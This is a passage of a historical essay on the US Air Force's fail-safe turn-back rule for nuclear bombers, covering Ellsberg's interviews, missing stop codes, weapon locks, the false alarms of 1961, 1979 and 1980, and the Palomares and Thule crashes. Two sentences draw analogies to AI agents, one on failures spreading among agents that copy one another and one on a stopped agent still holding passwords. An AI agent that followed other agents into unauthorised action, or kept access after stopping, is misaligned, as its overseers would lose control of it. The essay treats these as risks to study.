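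The major told Ellsberg that he would launch his planes anyway if he thought they were in danger, since a commander had to protect his men. The pilots would fly to a rendezvous area and circle there, then attack if he sent an order and otherwise come home. He agreed that they would often be out of radio contact within minutes. Ellsberg asked what they would do if the alarm was false and no order came. The major thought they would come back, then added, "Most of them." He said that if one of them broke away to attack a target, "they might as well all go."

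In the 1958 memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, General White had told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the procedure ensured the "entire force" would turn back without a go-code. White was describing an instruction to SAC's crews, while the major was predicting what ten men he had trained would do. The major's answer is better evidence about pilots, but it is one officer's guess about one small unit, which is too little to estimate a rate for SAC.

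Ellsberg was also recalling a conversation from almost sixty years earlier. In 1969, he had copied his notes from these trips and related government papers, intending to publish them. In *The Doomsday Machine*, a review of the memoir, Perkovich (2018) explains that Ellsberg's brother buried the papers near a river and a flood carried them away. Norris (2018) writes in *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age* that Ellsberg later put some of the lost documents on his website, with notes and memos from his files.

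Another review, Knock LA's *A Global Suicide Vest*, quotes the memoir's version of the major's answer, which has the same afterthought. Ellsberg told the story consistently, but both versions come from him. The review also places the commander who would launch without authority at Kadena, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, while Ellsberg places him at Kunsan. Ellsberg is a safer source for the substance of what he heard, that a commander doubted his own pilots, than for the exact words. A report he wrote at the time, or a statement by the major, would be much stronger evidence.

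### Mistaking silence for war

Ellsberg's explanation of why a pilot might go on without orders came from Kadena. When he visited in 1960, the pilots on alert practised by running to their planes and starting the engines, but they never took off. Each plane had a bomb under its belly that was designed to be carried inside an aircraft. A crash might scatter plutonium or even set off a partial nuclear explosion.

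A pilot who took off with his bomb would therefore be doing it for the first time. Ellsberg thought such a pilot would "almost surely" conclude that war had begun, and according to Knock LA, the pilots he spoke to agreed. Atmospheric conditions over the Pacific also often cut radio contact, sometimes for long periods. A pilot who heard nothing could easily suppose he had missed the go-code, or that an attack had already killed the people who would send it.

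Made-up numbers show how the lack of practice and the poor radio would work together. Suppose a pilot taking off with a bomb for the first time thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the war is real. If it is, headquarters will send the go-code, but the radio delivers it only half the time. If the alarm is false, no code will come. If he hears nothing, he should still put the chance of war at about 82 per cent. With a radio that delivers 95 per cent of messages, he should put it at about 31 per cent. Practice would help even more. A pilot who had taken off on many drills might start at 10 per cent, and hearing nothing would lower that to about 5 per cent even with the bad radio.

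Under positive control, the pilot is not supposed to make this calculation. He must turn back even if he is nearly certain that war has begun, because other people are responsible for deciding whether he attacks. Ellsberg worried that pilots would make it anyway and treat silence as one more clue about the war, although under the rule it was an order to go home.

This argument is weaker for SAC's crews. Time reported that they constantly took off on practice alerts and flew towards the fail-safe point, so they could not have inferred much from a launch alone. Their bombers also carried several men, and by 1963 the Air Force was describing a system in which crew members had to act together to drop a bomb. A pilot alone in a fighter-bomber had nobody to object. But SAC's crews had little experience of being launched with live weapons in a real alarm, which was the situation Ellsberg had in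 mind.

### One plane and then the rest

The major's remark about the others following describes a different failure from misreading silence, because a pilot who follows may know that no go-code has come. He may reason that one bomb will start the war anyway, and that the enemy will hit back whether the other nine planes attack or go home. Repeating the rule to him would not answer that argument. Failures could spread in the same way among AI agents that can see one another's work.

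If pilots copy one another, an attack can be much larger. Suppose each of ten pilots has a 95 per cent chance of turning back, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attacks is then about 40 per cent, and the average number of attacking planes is 0.5. If the other nine follow whenever one attacks, the chance of an attack is still about 40 per cent, but the average rises to four.

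Ellsberg saw that one pilot could also use the radio to get the others to join him in an attack. Each pilot carried an envelope with groups of four digits printed on the outside. An order to attack contained eight digits. If the first four matched a group on the outside, the pilot opened the envelope and compared the other four with the numbers inside. This would expose a false message from someone who did not have the numbers, but every pilot had them. A pilot at the rendezvous point who believed that the war had started could open his envelope and send the rest of his group an order that would pass every check, because the procedure could not show who had sent the numbers.

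Other pilots can also hold an attack back. Perkovich describes an Indian air strike on 24 June 1999, during the Kargil conflict with Pakistan. One Jaguar aircraft had marked a Pakistani base with a laser, and a second was about to bomb it. A superior officer flying nearby doubted whether they were on the right side of the line dividing the two armies, partly because he knew the flight commander was excitable. The officer told the second pilot to drop the bomb on the Indian side. The weapon was conventional, and the pilots did not know that Pakistan's prime minister and army chief were at the base. Flying with others does not always spread an error, but the officer who intervened here had both the rank to do so and a reason to doubt.

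A version of the major's reasoning worried the White House too. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), the adviser Carl Kaysen considered what would happen if SAC launched its bombers during the Berlin crisis and then decided the alarm was false. The alert force made up a third of the bombers and missiles in the plan and carried nearly half the weapons. After six hours, it would be near the line where it had to turn back, and another 22 per cent of the whole force would have taken off behind it. Once home, the bombers would need about eight hours before they could launch again. Kaysen warned that leaders might refuse to accept that any alarm was false, because accepting it would leave the country weaker during a crisis. So once the planes were in the air, the pressure to go on could affect the people who sent the go-code as well as those who waited for it.

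### Calling back after the go-code

Once a crew had accepted a valid go-code, only a new message could stop them. Time assured its readers in 1958 that SAC could send one until the bombs dropped, but Ellsberg told The Real News Network that he knew from both the Pacific and SAC that "there was no way for a stop order to go out authenticated".

The two statements are partly compatible. SAC could speak to any bomber whose radio worked, so it could ask the crew to come home. But it had taught its crews to distrust messages they could not authenticate. If no code for stopping existed, crews could not have distinguished a real presidential order from a Soviet trick. Ellsberg's complaint was also limited to what happened after the order to attack. His memoir, as Knock LA quotes it, describes pilots circling before that order while they waited for "an Execute or a Return message".

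Ellsberg said the reason usually given for having no stop code was that the Soviet Union might learn it and use it to turn back an American attack. This makes some sense, because a false stop message could save the Soviet Union, while a false go-code would bring bombs down on its own cities. The Air Force could have reduced the danger by changing the code often or requiring a second message to confirm it, but this would have made a real stop order less likely to get through.

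Air Force officers gave Ellsberg another explanation, which they called the real concern. Bombers needed hours to reach the Soviet Union, and in that time the president might get "cold feet" or accept an offer of surrender. The officers expected the attack to bring victory and did not want anyone to be able to cancel it halfway. If that was the motive, the missing code was a deliberate limit on the president's power. This serious charge depends on Ellsberg's account of what unnamed officers told him.

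Some support comes from questions that General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, sent to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in September 1961. General Power was to answer them at a meeting with the president the next day. In one question, the president assumed that he could stop the attack whenever he heard that the enemy had surrendered, and asked whether he was right. The cover note for the questions, attached to Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, lists "alleged weaknesses" of the war plan. One was that it was difficult or impossible to stop the schedule of strikes without dangerous confusion. Another was that if a target was due to receive four bombs and the enemy surrendered after two, nobody could hold back the other two.

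These papers show that in 1961 the White House did not know whether the president could stop an attack, three years after Time had reported that he could. They also show that people there worried about the case Ellsberg says the officers had in mind, a surrender while the bombers were on their way. But the papers record questions about the alleged weakness and don't establish whether it existed. They may also not be fully independent of Ellsberg's account, since he was working that year to reform the war plans.

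Six days before Taylor's questions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy in a briefing that positive control would make it possible to withhold attacks on a whole class of targets, such as cities. They warned that there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan" after the order to execute it. Headquarters could withhold an attack without a stop code, by not sending the go-code to the bombers concerned. The briefing does not describe how anyone would call back a bomber that already had its go-code.

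Kaysen proposed an alternative to the war plan, a surprise raid on Soviet missile and bomber bases by a few dozen aircraft. He wrote that SAC could recall the raid before it did any damage, and he listed this first among its advantages over the existing plan. Censors removed the passage explaining why. He may have thought that the existing plan was harder to stop, or only that a small raid might turn back before the Soviet Union noticed it. Kaysen was an economist sketching a plan that he said still needed detailed study, so his remark is weak evidence that SAC had a working stop code.

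The best clue about recall at SAC in 1964 is Red Dot 7, the order that may have called off an attack. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, notes that Air Force doctrine from 2009, updated in 2011, gives the president sole authority over the "execution and termination" of nuclear operations. This establishes who may order a stop today, but not that crews in 1964 could have authenticated such an order.

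This evidence favours Ellsberg's claim for about 1960 and 1961. He had asked at the bases about the procedure, and the president's question is hard to explain if a stop order was a familiar part of the war plan. His claim is strongest for the Pacific, where he did his interviews. For SAC's bombers in 1958, the only evidence is Time's assurance and Ellsberg's general statement, which conflict.

### General Power's answer

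Power was the officer best placed to settle the matter, and he met Kennedy on 20 September 1961. Only a brief record of the meeting is available. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, observes that little of it bears directly on the president's questions. Much of the talk was about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Three weeks later, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied to criticisms of the war plan. He called the plan "far better than anything previously in existence" and promised more flexibility in the next one.

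Power described the meeting to Ellsberg in an interview on 1 December 1964 (Power 1964, *Thomas S. Power Oral History Interview*). He remembered asking for the appointment to urge President Kennedy to resume spy flights over the Soviet Union, and telling him that the Soviet missile programme might be two or three times as large as the official estimate, or more. His account of the meeting does not mention stopping an attack. The interview took place only three years after the meeting, but Power had gone there to talk about missiles, and people remember what mattered to them.

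A report that Power objected to recall devices comes from Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapons and their safety. The book came out nearly half a century after Power retired, so the report can be no more reliable than the document or interview behind it. It would fit with what the Air Force officers told Ellsberg. But in 1957 Power asked for authority to launch bombers "on a recall basis", so if he did object, he cannot have been objecting to turning bombers round before they had a go-code.

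A missile could be recalled only by destroying it in flight. Ellsberg pointed out that test missiles fired from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California carry a device to do this in case they go off course. Missiles armed for war do not, and he gave the familiar reason that an enemy might learn the code.

### Rules and locks

Don Clawson, a former pilot, wrote in 2003 that B-52s had no electronic lock on their bombs. He was correcting the films *Dr. Strangelove* and *Thirteen Days*, which he thought had led audiences to believe there was one. Burr quotes him as still amazed that SAC had trusted its crews so completely.

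Clawson was writing about forty years after the period of those films, but his statement still has some authority because he was describing equipment rather than a conversation or a motive. A crew trained to drop nuclear weapons would have known whether it needed a code to arm them. His evidence does not cover every model of bomb or later years. It also covers only what crews could do, and he did not say that any crew had ever wanted to attack without orders.

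At first, the United States controlled its nuclear weapons by keeping them away from the armed forces. President Truman left the bombs with a civilian agency, and in July 1948 he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* explains that bombs then had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. Bombers on fifteen-minute alert made this kind of control impossible, because the weapons had to be on board before anyone decided to use them, and control then depended entirely on the crew's obedience.

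Coded locks called permissive action links came later. A lock keeps a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. If crews receive the code only as part of a real order to attack, a crew that hears nothing cannot cause a nuclear explosion, whatever it believes about the war. Without a lock, positive control relies on the crew to hold back from an attack it is able to make. A lock would have dealt with both dangers at Kunsan, since neither a pilot who misread the silence nor those who followed him could have armed their bombs.

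Ellsberg recalled that he was one of many people pressing for locks on SAC's weapons, and that the locks took a long time to arrive even though Kennedy wanted them. He didn't say what year the bombers got them. The Navy resisted locks on its submarines' missiles until the 1990s because it feared that a submarine out of radio contact would never receive the code. Stopping by default usually carries this risk, and a lock increases it. A crew bound only by a rule can still decide to break it if it is sure that headquarters has been destroyed, but it can't use a locked weapon without the code.

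A lock also depends on its code being secret. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the code for the missiles' locks to eight zeros, and that everyone knew it. Ellsberg recounts that Robert McNamara, who had ordered the locks, was "amazed and enraged" when Blair told him long afterwards. The Air Force has denied that a code of eight zeros was ever used to enable a Minuteman. Blair had worked with the equipment and the Air Force had an interest in denying the story, but neither statement is a record from the time. The dispute is about missiles, so it isn't direct evidence about bombers.

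Even with locks on their bombs, bombers would have been hard to call back once the crew had received and entered the code. The bomb would then work, and stopping the attack would again have depended on a message reaching the aircraft and the crew believing it.

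## What alerts and accidents showed

A false alarm would have fully tested positive control only if armed bombers had taken off and reached the fail-safe point without receiving a go-code. By April 1958, according to Time, no alarm over unidentified radar signals had gone that far. In four later well-documented alarms, SAC's bombers did not take off.

| Alarm | What SAC's bomber crews did | How long it lasted |
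|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1961 | Taxied to the runways | Contact returned after about four minutes |
| 9 November 1979 | Stayed at normal readiness | Under six minutes, by the Pentagon's account |
| 3 June 1980 | Started their engines | SAC stood down 33 minutes after the first false display |
| 6 June 1980 | Started their engines | SAC stood down after 17 minutes |

The turn-back rule therefore played no part in stopping these alarms. They are evidence about an earlier stage, when officers had minutes to decide how much to trust a warning.

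### Dead lines in 1961

At five o'clock one morning during the Berlin crisis, lights at SAC's headquarters in Omaha indicated trouble with the missile-warning radars in the far north. Officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too. Fryklund (1962) told the story the following spring in *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in the Washington Star. Later accounts usually date the alarm to 24 November 1961 and name the radar station at Thule in Greenland.

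SAC's officers thought an enemy would logically destroy the radars first, so the silence could mean that an attack had begun. But intelligence had picked up no Soviet preparations, and the Soviet Union was thought to have too few missiles and bombers to win. General Power ordered every alert bomber to the runway, ready to take off, without waiting for an explanation.

SAC was treating silence as a reason to ready its bombers, whereas a crew at the fail-safe point had to go home if it heard nothing. The two rules are consistent because moving a bomber to a runway takes little effort and is easy to undo. Silence can be a good reason to take that precaution and still be a very bad reason to drop a bomb.

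Contact came back after a little over four minutes, and nobody had attacked the radars or Colorado Springs. Power let the bombers keep moving anyway. Twelve and a half minutes after his order, half of SAC's bombers were waiting to take off, which pleased officers who had doubted that SAC could meet its new goal of having half the force ready.

So many lines failed at once because they all ran together at one point, where the fault occurred. SAC had believed that its duplicate and even triplicate circuits made such a failure impossible. A popular retelling in Mental Floss attributes the fault to an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. Fryklund wrote that officials would not publish the exact cause.

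The officials who released the story wanted to show there had been no danger of accidental war. Fryklund argued that the turn-back rule would have prevented an attack even if Power had launched the bombers, and that leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. But no crew took off that morning, so the alarm was no new evidence that the rule would have worked.

### Test data in 1979

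NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the warning system, was testing software on 9 November 1979 when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on its live displays. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the test software had moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain, and that the many accounts blaming someone for loading a training tape distort what happened. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

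Later writers disagree with the official account of what the bombers did. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes nuclear bomber crews going to their planes, and Kimball (2019) wrote that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for the nuclear forces. Odom (1979) forwarded Brown's report to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm*.

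Brown is a better source on the bombers than later writers. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he wrote his top secret memorandum within two weeks of the event and admitted other mistakes in it. Air defence fighters had taken off, and so had the airborne command post meant for the president, without the president aboard. Later writers may have confused these launches with action by SAC.

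Brown wrote to Carter that officers had conclusively judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. But a later National Security Archive posting reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the missiles appeared on its screens. If the posting is right, the officers were much less certain than Brown said.

SAC and the Pentagon could tell that the attack was false because they also received data directly from satellites and radars. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such inconsistencies within a minute.

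### A faulty chip in 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. By 28 May 1980, a faulty chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. That day SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for SAC to alert its crews. Two longer alarms followed in June, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

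At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes, SAC had sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. It soon told them to shut the engines down but stay on board. The display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's showed 220 that had supposedly landed already. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the source for these figures and those for 28 May, Brown told Carter that no SAC aircraft had taxied or taken off.

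Officers recognised the error because the sensors had detected nothing, the command posts were getting different numbers, and the numbers did not follow a pattern expected in a real attack. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Its crew was following a procedure that had already started.

On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false missile warnings appeared again. SAC sent its crews to start their engines a second time. NORAD had installed software after the 3 June alarm to catch a repeat of the error, but the software did not work.

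NORAD then stopped sending its line checks in the format of an attack warning. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the crews on any indication of a missile attack. It changed that rule so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors.

The 1979 and 1980 alarms are easy to confuse because accounts disagree about which one prompted a famous telephone call. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report an attack, whose reported size grew to 2,200 missiles, and called again to say it was false just before Brzezinski was going to call Carter. Burr's 2001 collection dated this to 1980 but blamed an exercise tape, which is the explanation given for the 1979 alarm. The Archive's 2012 account moved the call to November 1979, while Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely because that alarm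 began in the middle of the night, and the Archive's later posting quotes Odom as saying he monitored the conference call about it. The story reached print through the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had heard it from Brzezinski, and one of them may have combined the two events.

### Armed bombers in the air

After the June alarms, Brown explained to Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) why SAC reacted to warnings that were probably false. Bombers on the ground needed time to escape, so SAC had to raise their readiness on any indication of missiles, however unlikely. The armed bombers that SAC had kept in the air in the 1960s did not need time to escape, but they could crash.

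SAC knew about this danger from the start. Before the Head Start trial of 1958, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, wanted the flights confined to one base in Maine, so that if a bomber crashed on take-off or landing and its conventional explosives went off, the radioactive material would contaminate only that base. According to Burr, a B-52 had caught fire there in June, and another crashed near the base in early September. Air Force leaders were sceptical of SAC's first report on the trial and sent it back. The final report called airborne alert feasible but did not settle how much it would wear out the aircraft.

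Airborne alert became routine in 1961 under the name Chrome Dome. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, SAC expanded it to more than 60 B-52s in the air at once for about a month. SAC's year-end figures, which show twelve bombers or fewer, do not reflect this peak.

These flights are the closest thing to a test of positive control with live weapons during a real crisis. Sixty bombers in the air for 30 days, on flights of 24 hours each, would make 1,800 flights. None ended in an attack. If each flight had the same, independent chance of an unauthorised attack, the upper limit on that chance would be about one in 600, at 95 per cent confidence. The sample is much larger than the 65 missions of the NOAHS ARK radio test. But the crews had taken off on a schedule and expected to come home, so they had less reason to think war had begun than a crew launched on a warning.

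On 17 January 1966, a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village in southern Spain. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in two of them went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over fields and houses. A third landed largely intact, and the fourth fell into the sea, where the US Navy took almost three months to find and raise it.

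Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 near Thule. The crew bailed out and all but one survived. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs went off. Burr notes that American officials had never asked Denmark, which governed Greenland, for permission to fly nuclear weapons over it. SAC ended the airborne alert flights soon afterwards.

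In both accidents, the bombs' safety features did their most important job, which was to prevent a nuclear explosion. The turn-back rule was irrelevant because nobody had ordered these crews to attack and nobody had disobeyed. Positive control made it possible to hold armed bombers just short of an attack for a long time. The danger came from keeping them in the air, with daily refuelling, and it grew with every hour flown, whether or not a go-code came. An AI agent that has stopped but still holds passwords and half-finished work would also need someone to make it safe.

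### Sagan and his critics

The bomber that crashed near Thule had been circling the base so that SAC could check whether the radar station was still there if the lines went dead again. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, discusses the crash in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The flight was meant to guard against false alarms, but if the bomber had hit the radar station, SAC would have lost the radar, the lines and the aircraft at the same moment, which could have caused a very convincing false alarm.

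Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale. Wentworth repeats a story from a man stationed at Thule, who said the crash damaged a cable in the system for detecting nuclear explosions. For a time, SAC supposedly believed that a nuclear bomb had hit the base. The story is second-hand and needs support from an official record, but it describes the kind of failure Sagan had in mind.

Sagan argues more broadly that serious accidents are normal in complicated organisations whose parts depend closely on one another, and that extra safeguards add parts that can fail, sometimes together. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, defence officials blamed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip or a wrong tape and avoided asking whether the system was badly designed. He thought they had persuaded themselves that it was foolproof, the word General Twining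 had used for the fail-safe procedure in 1958. A false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have escalated further.

Hart and Goldwater were more reassuring at the time, writing that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. People had correctly recognized that the machines' information was false. In the senators' view, starting the engines was prudent, and senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before any bomber attacked. Peter Huessy, in Warrior Maven, cites their report to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated.

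Their figures show that alarms rarely reached senior commanders. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about signals from the sensors or changes to them, and 147 more about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a conference at the next level, which brought in senior commanders. None led to the highest level, which would have brought in the president.

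Hart and Goldwater make the stronger case about how close June 1980 came to war. No bomber moved, the sensors were working, and officers doubted the displays within minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, stated that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", which is a much weaker claim than that they nearly caused a war.

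Sagan is more convincing about how much confidence the good outcomes justify. Most of those 3,703 conferences dealt with familiar events, such as natural heat sources that resembled missiles in satellite data. The surprises came from failures inside the computers and communications. NORAD thought these happened two or three times a year, but it had kept no record of them before June 1980, so nobody could calculate how often officers had handled them well. Brown nevertheless told Carter there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

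Sagan's charge that officials were reluctant to learn seems too strong for these cases. After 1961, the Air Force separated the lines. NORAD launched fighters in 1979 but not in June 1980, and SAC rewrote its alert rule after the second June alarm. But in each case the organisation learned of the weakness from an alarm, and the first repair failed on 6 June.

### Bombers off alert

SAC kept bombers on ground alert until 1991, when the Cold War was ending. President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September that he was taking them off alert, and the crews stood down the next day.

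American bombers have not returned to routine nuclear alert. *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024, reproduced in Common Dreams, 2024) says the bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. The weapons are stored at bomber bases, where crews can load them quickly. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) still counts these weapons as being at the bases.

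The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which had limited the force, expired in February 2026. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reported that the Air Force was prepared, if ordered, to restore nuclear capability to the 30 of its 76 B-52s that the treaty had restricted to conventional weapons. This would not by itself put any bombers on alert.

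With the bombs in storage, a crew that misunderstood an order or a silence could not carry out a nuclear attack. But a surprise attack could destroy the bombers before anyone loaded them, which is the risk SAC was trying to avoid in the 1950s. The United States can accept that risk more easily now because it also has missiles in submarines, which are hard to find.

### What a record without accidental attacks can prove

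No American bomber carried out an accidental nuclear attack in the 33 years between White's order of 1958 and the end of bomber alert in 1991. This record rules out a very high risk but not a serious one. If the chance of such an attack had been 2 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would still have been about even. At 8 per cent a year, it would have been about 6 per cent, which is low but not negligible.

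The peaceful record also reflects a selection effect. An accidental attack that led to a full nuclear war might have left few historians to record it, so historians would be likely to look back on a long peace whether the risk had been small or they had been lucky.

Alarms that were stopped early are more informative than a count of years without a war, but each one tests only the safeguards it reached. The 1980 alarms tested whether officers would compare a display with the sensors, but not whether a crew would turn back. Fryklund wrote in 1962 that any one of several layers of checks would have stopped an attack. If three checks each failed independently once in 100 alarms, all three would fail together once in a million. But if a shared fault defeated all three once in 1,000 alarms, the risk of their failing together would be about 1,000 times higher, and a few dozen safely stopped alarms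 would not reveal the difference.

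## Arguments over whether the procedure prevented accidental war

SAC could not point to a false alarm that the turn-back rule had stopped, so its defenders argued from how the rule worked, and their critics did much the same. Hardly anyone on either side had evidence of what would happen in a real launch.

### A war that needs a signal

Albert Wohlstetter, one of the RAND analysts behind the 1956 report R-290, thought that bombers should attack only if they received an order to do so, known as a positive signal. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, called such signals "essential to avoid war by accident or miscalculation". They noted that false information and "ominous lapses of communications" were common in the hours before the great war decisions of the past. Bombers that need a signal to attack would return home if communications lapsed.

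Part of the case for positive control is true by logic alone. If crews follow the rule and never accept a false go-code, a broken radio link cannot cause an attack. Whether crews would follow the rule and whether anyone could fake the code are questions of fact. The argument also leaves out what leaders might decide to do once the bombers were in the air. General White claimed much more than this argument supports when he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk".

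Wohlstetter and Rowen were more careful. They suggested weapon locks that would open only with a code from a responsible command, which would have made the argument depend less on obedience. They also saw that if a force waits for a signal, an enemy could defeat it by destroying whoever sends the signal, so they wanted very strong or mobile command centres and communications that would keep working for days.

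The National Security Council's planning board used a related argument in July 1960, when it preferred bombers to missiles for launching on warning because bombers could come back. That was a sound reason to launch bombers first, but it did not show that launching on warning was safe.

### The Soviet complaint

On 18 April 1958, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested that American bombers carrying nuclear weapons had repeatedly flown over the Arctic towards his country. He cited a United Press report that the bombers took off whenever blurred shapes on American radar looked like missiles. The shapes had turned out to be meteors or electronic interference.

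In the text circulated by the United Nations, Gromyko asked what would happen if America's nervous generals did not recognise a meteor in time and the bombers flew on towards the Soviet frontier. He said the Soviet Union would then have to act at once to remove the threat. He also asked what would happen if the Soviet air force followed the American example, since meteors showed up on Soviet radar too.

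Under positive control, the bombers would turn back at the fail-safe point even if nobody noticed the mistake, so Gromyko's first question was wrong to assume that they would keep going until someone did. His assumption about the weapons was also doubtful, since SAC had not yet flown them fully assembled. But his second question did not depend on either point, because a Soviet radar operator could not see what orders a crew had or whether its bombs would work.

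Moscow aimed most of its broadcasts about the flights at foreigners, according to *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), a confidential report by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the American agency that monitored foreign radio. In the 21 weeks before mid-April, Moscow broadcast 119 commentaries on the danger of the flights, including three to Soviet listeners. In the fortnight after Gromyko's protest it broadcast 249, including 15 to Soviet listeners. The pattern suggests that Moscow was chiefly trying to divide the United States from its allies, though a government seriously worried about accidental war might also have kept quiet about it at home.

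President Eisenhower had the same worry in private. On 7 March, six weeks before the protest, he discussed a Soviet complaint that an American jet had crossed the border in the Far East. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the affair, his military advisers had pressed him to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be moving towards the United States. He thought Soviet leaders might take the same attitude and mistake an overflight for the start of a nuclear war. He was talking about flights into Soviet airspace, which SAC's bombers were supposed to avoid, but his reasoning was the same as Gromyko's, and he had no propaganda motive for it.

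### When both sides launch

War could still start even if both countries had a rule like SAC's, every crew obeyed it and every radio worked.

1. American radar picks up a meteor shower. SAC launches its alert bombers as far as the fail-safe point.
2. Soviet radar, or a Soviet listening post, detects a large force heading north. Soviet commanders cannot tell whether it will turn back, so they launch their own bombers as a precaution.
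3. American radar now shows real aircraft coming from the Soviet Union. An alarm that officers were about to dismiss seems to have been right.
4. The American bombers approach the fail-safe point. If they go home, they will be on the ground for hours, refuelling, while the Soviet bombers may still be in the air.
5. One government decides that the other is about to attack and sends the go-code.

In this story, the war starts because a leader chooses to attack. Nobody disobeys an order or misses a message, and the rule works as Wohlstetter intended.

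The third move is dangerous because each side may treat the other's reaction as independent evidence of an attack. Suppose American officers give the first alarm a 1 per cent chance of being real, and that a real attack would certainly put Soviet bombers in the air. If that many Soviet bombers would be flying only one time in a thousand without an attack, seeing them raises the chance of a real attack to about 91 per cent. But if Soviet commanders answer half of all American launches with their own, the chance is only about 2 per cent. Officers who forgot that their own launch might have caused the Soviet one would therefore greatly overestimate the chance of an attack.

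Experienced people can easily make mistakes of this kind. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian and Albert's wife, studied the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and found that there had been "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*). Unlike the Americans in 1941, who missed a real attack, the officers in this example would believe in a false one, but they too would have to pick out a few meaningful signs from many misleading ones.

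The logic shows only that such a war is possible. How likely it was in 1958 depended mainly on whether the Soviet Union would have noticed the launch. The Joint Chiefs expected that it would not. The sequence would have stopped at the second move if they were right, if the Soviet air force had no bombers ready, or if its commanders preferred to wait.

Eisenhower suggested that crews might circle at the turning point, according to a briefing note published by the Office of the Historian. This would have lowered the risk of accidental war by giving the president longer to wait for better evidence before deciding whether to send the go-code. But it would also have added risk, because the bombers would have stayed near the fail-safe point for longer, giving Soviet commanders more time to find them and wonder what they were doing.

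A Soviet commander who knew about the turn-back rule would have had some reason to wait before responding to approaching bombers, so keeping the rule secret increased the danger. Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, sent papers to the White House showing that the idea had been public since November 1957. But according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*, the president was distressed that the Department of Defense had approved the press releases that led to the Soviet protest. Although publicity had prompted that protest, it was also the only way Soviet officers could learn that the bombers were meant to turn back. They would still have had to trust the Air Force, since a country planning a surprise attack would make the same claim.

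### The votes in the Security Council

The Security Council took up the complaint on 21 April. The Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, submitted a draft resolution calling on the United States to stop sending nuclear-armed aircraft towards other countries' frontiers, then withdrew it the same day. He brought it back a week later with an added paragraph looking forward to a summit conference.

The United States responded by proposing international inspection of the Arctic. The UN Security Council's *Summary Statement by the Secretary-General* (1958) describes a zone covering roughly everything north of the Arctic Circle, where inspectors would guard against surprise attack. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Denmark and Norway were to start work on the technical arrangements at once.

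The American delegation had not been eager to propose anything. Herter told Eisenhower on 21 April that it would be wiser not to file a resolution if the Council could deal with the matter in one session. Officials had drafted several resolutions in case they were needed. One draft, attached to *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter*, only expressed hope that diplomacy would lead to agreement. Proposing the inspection zone was therefore partly a tactical choice, though the idea was not new, since a UN disarmament committee had considered such a zone the previous August.

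The Council voted on 2 May.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
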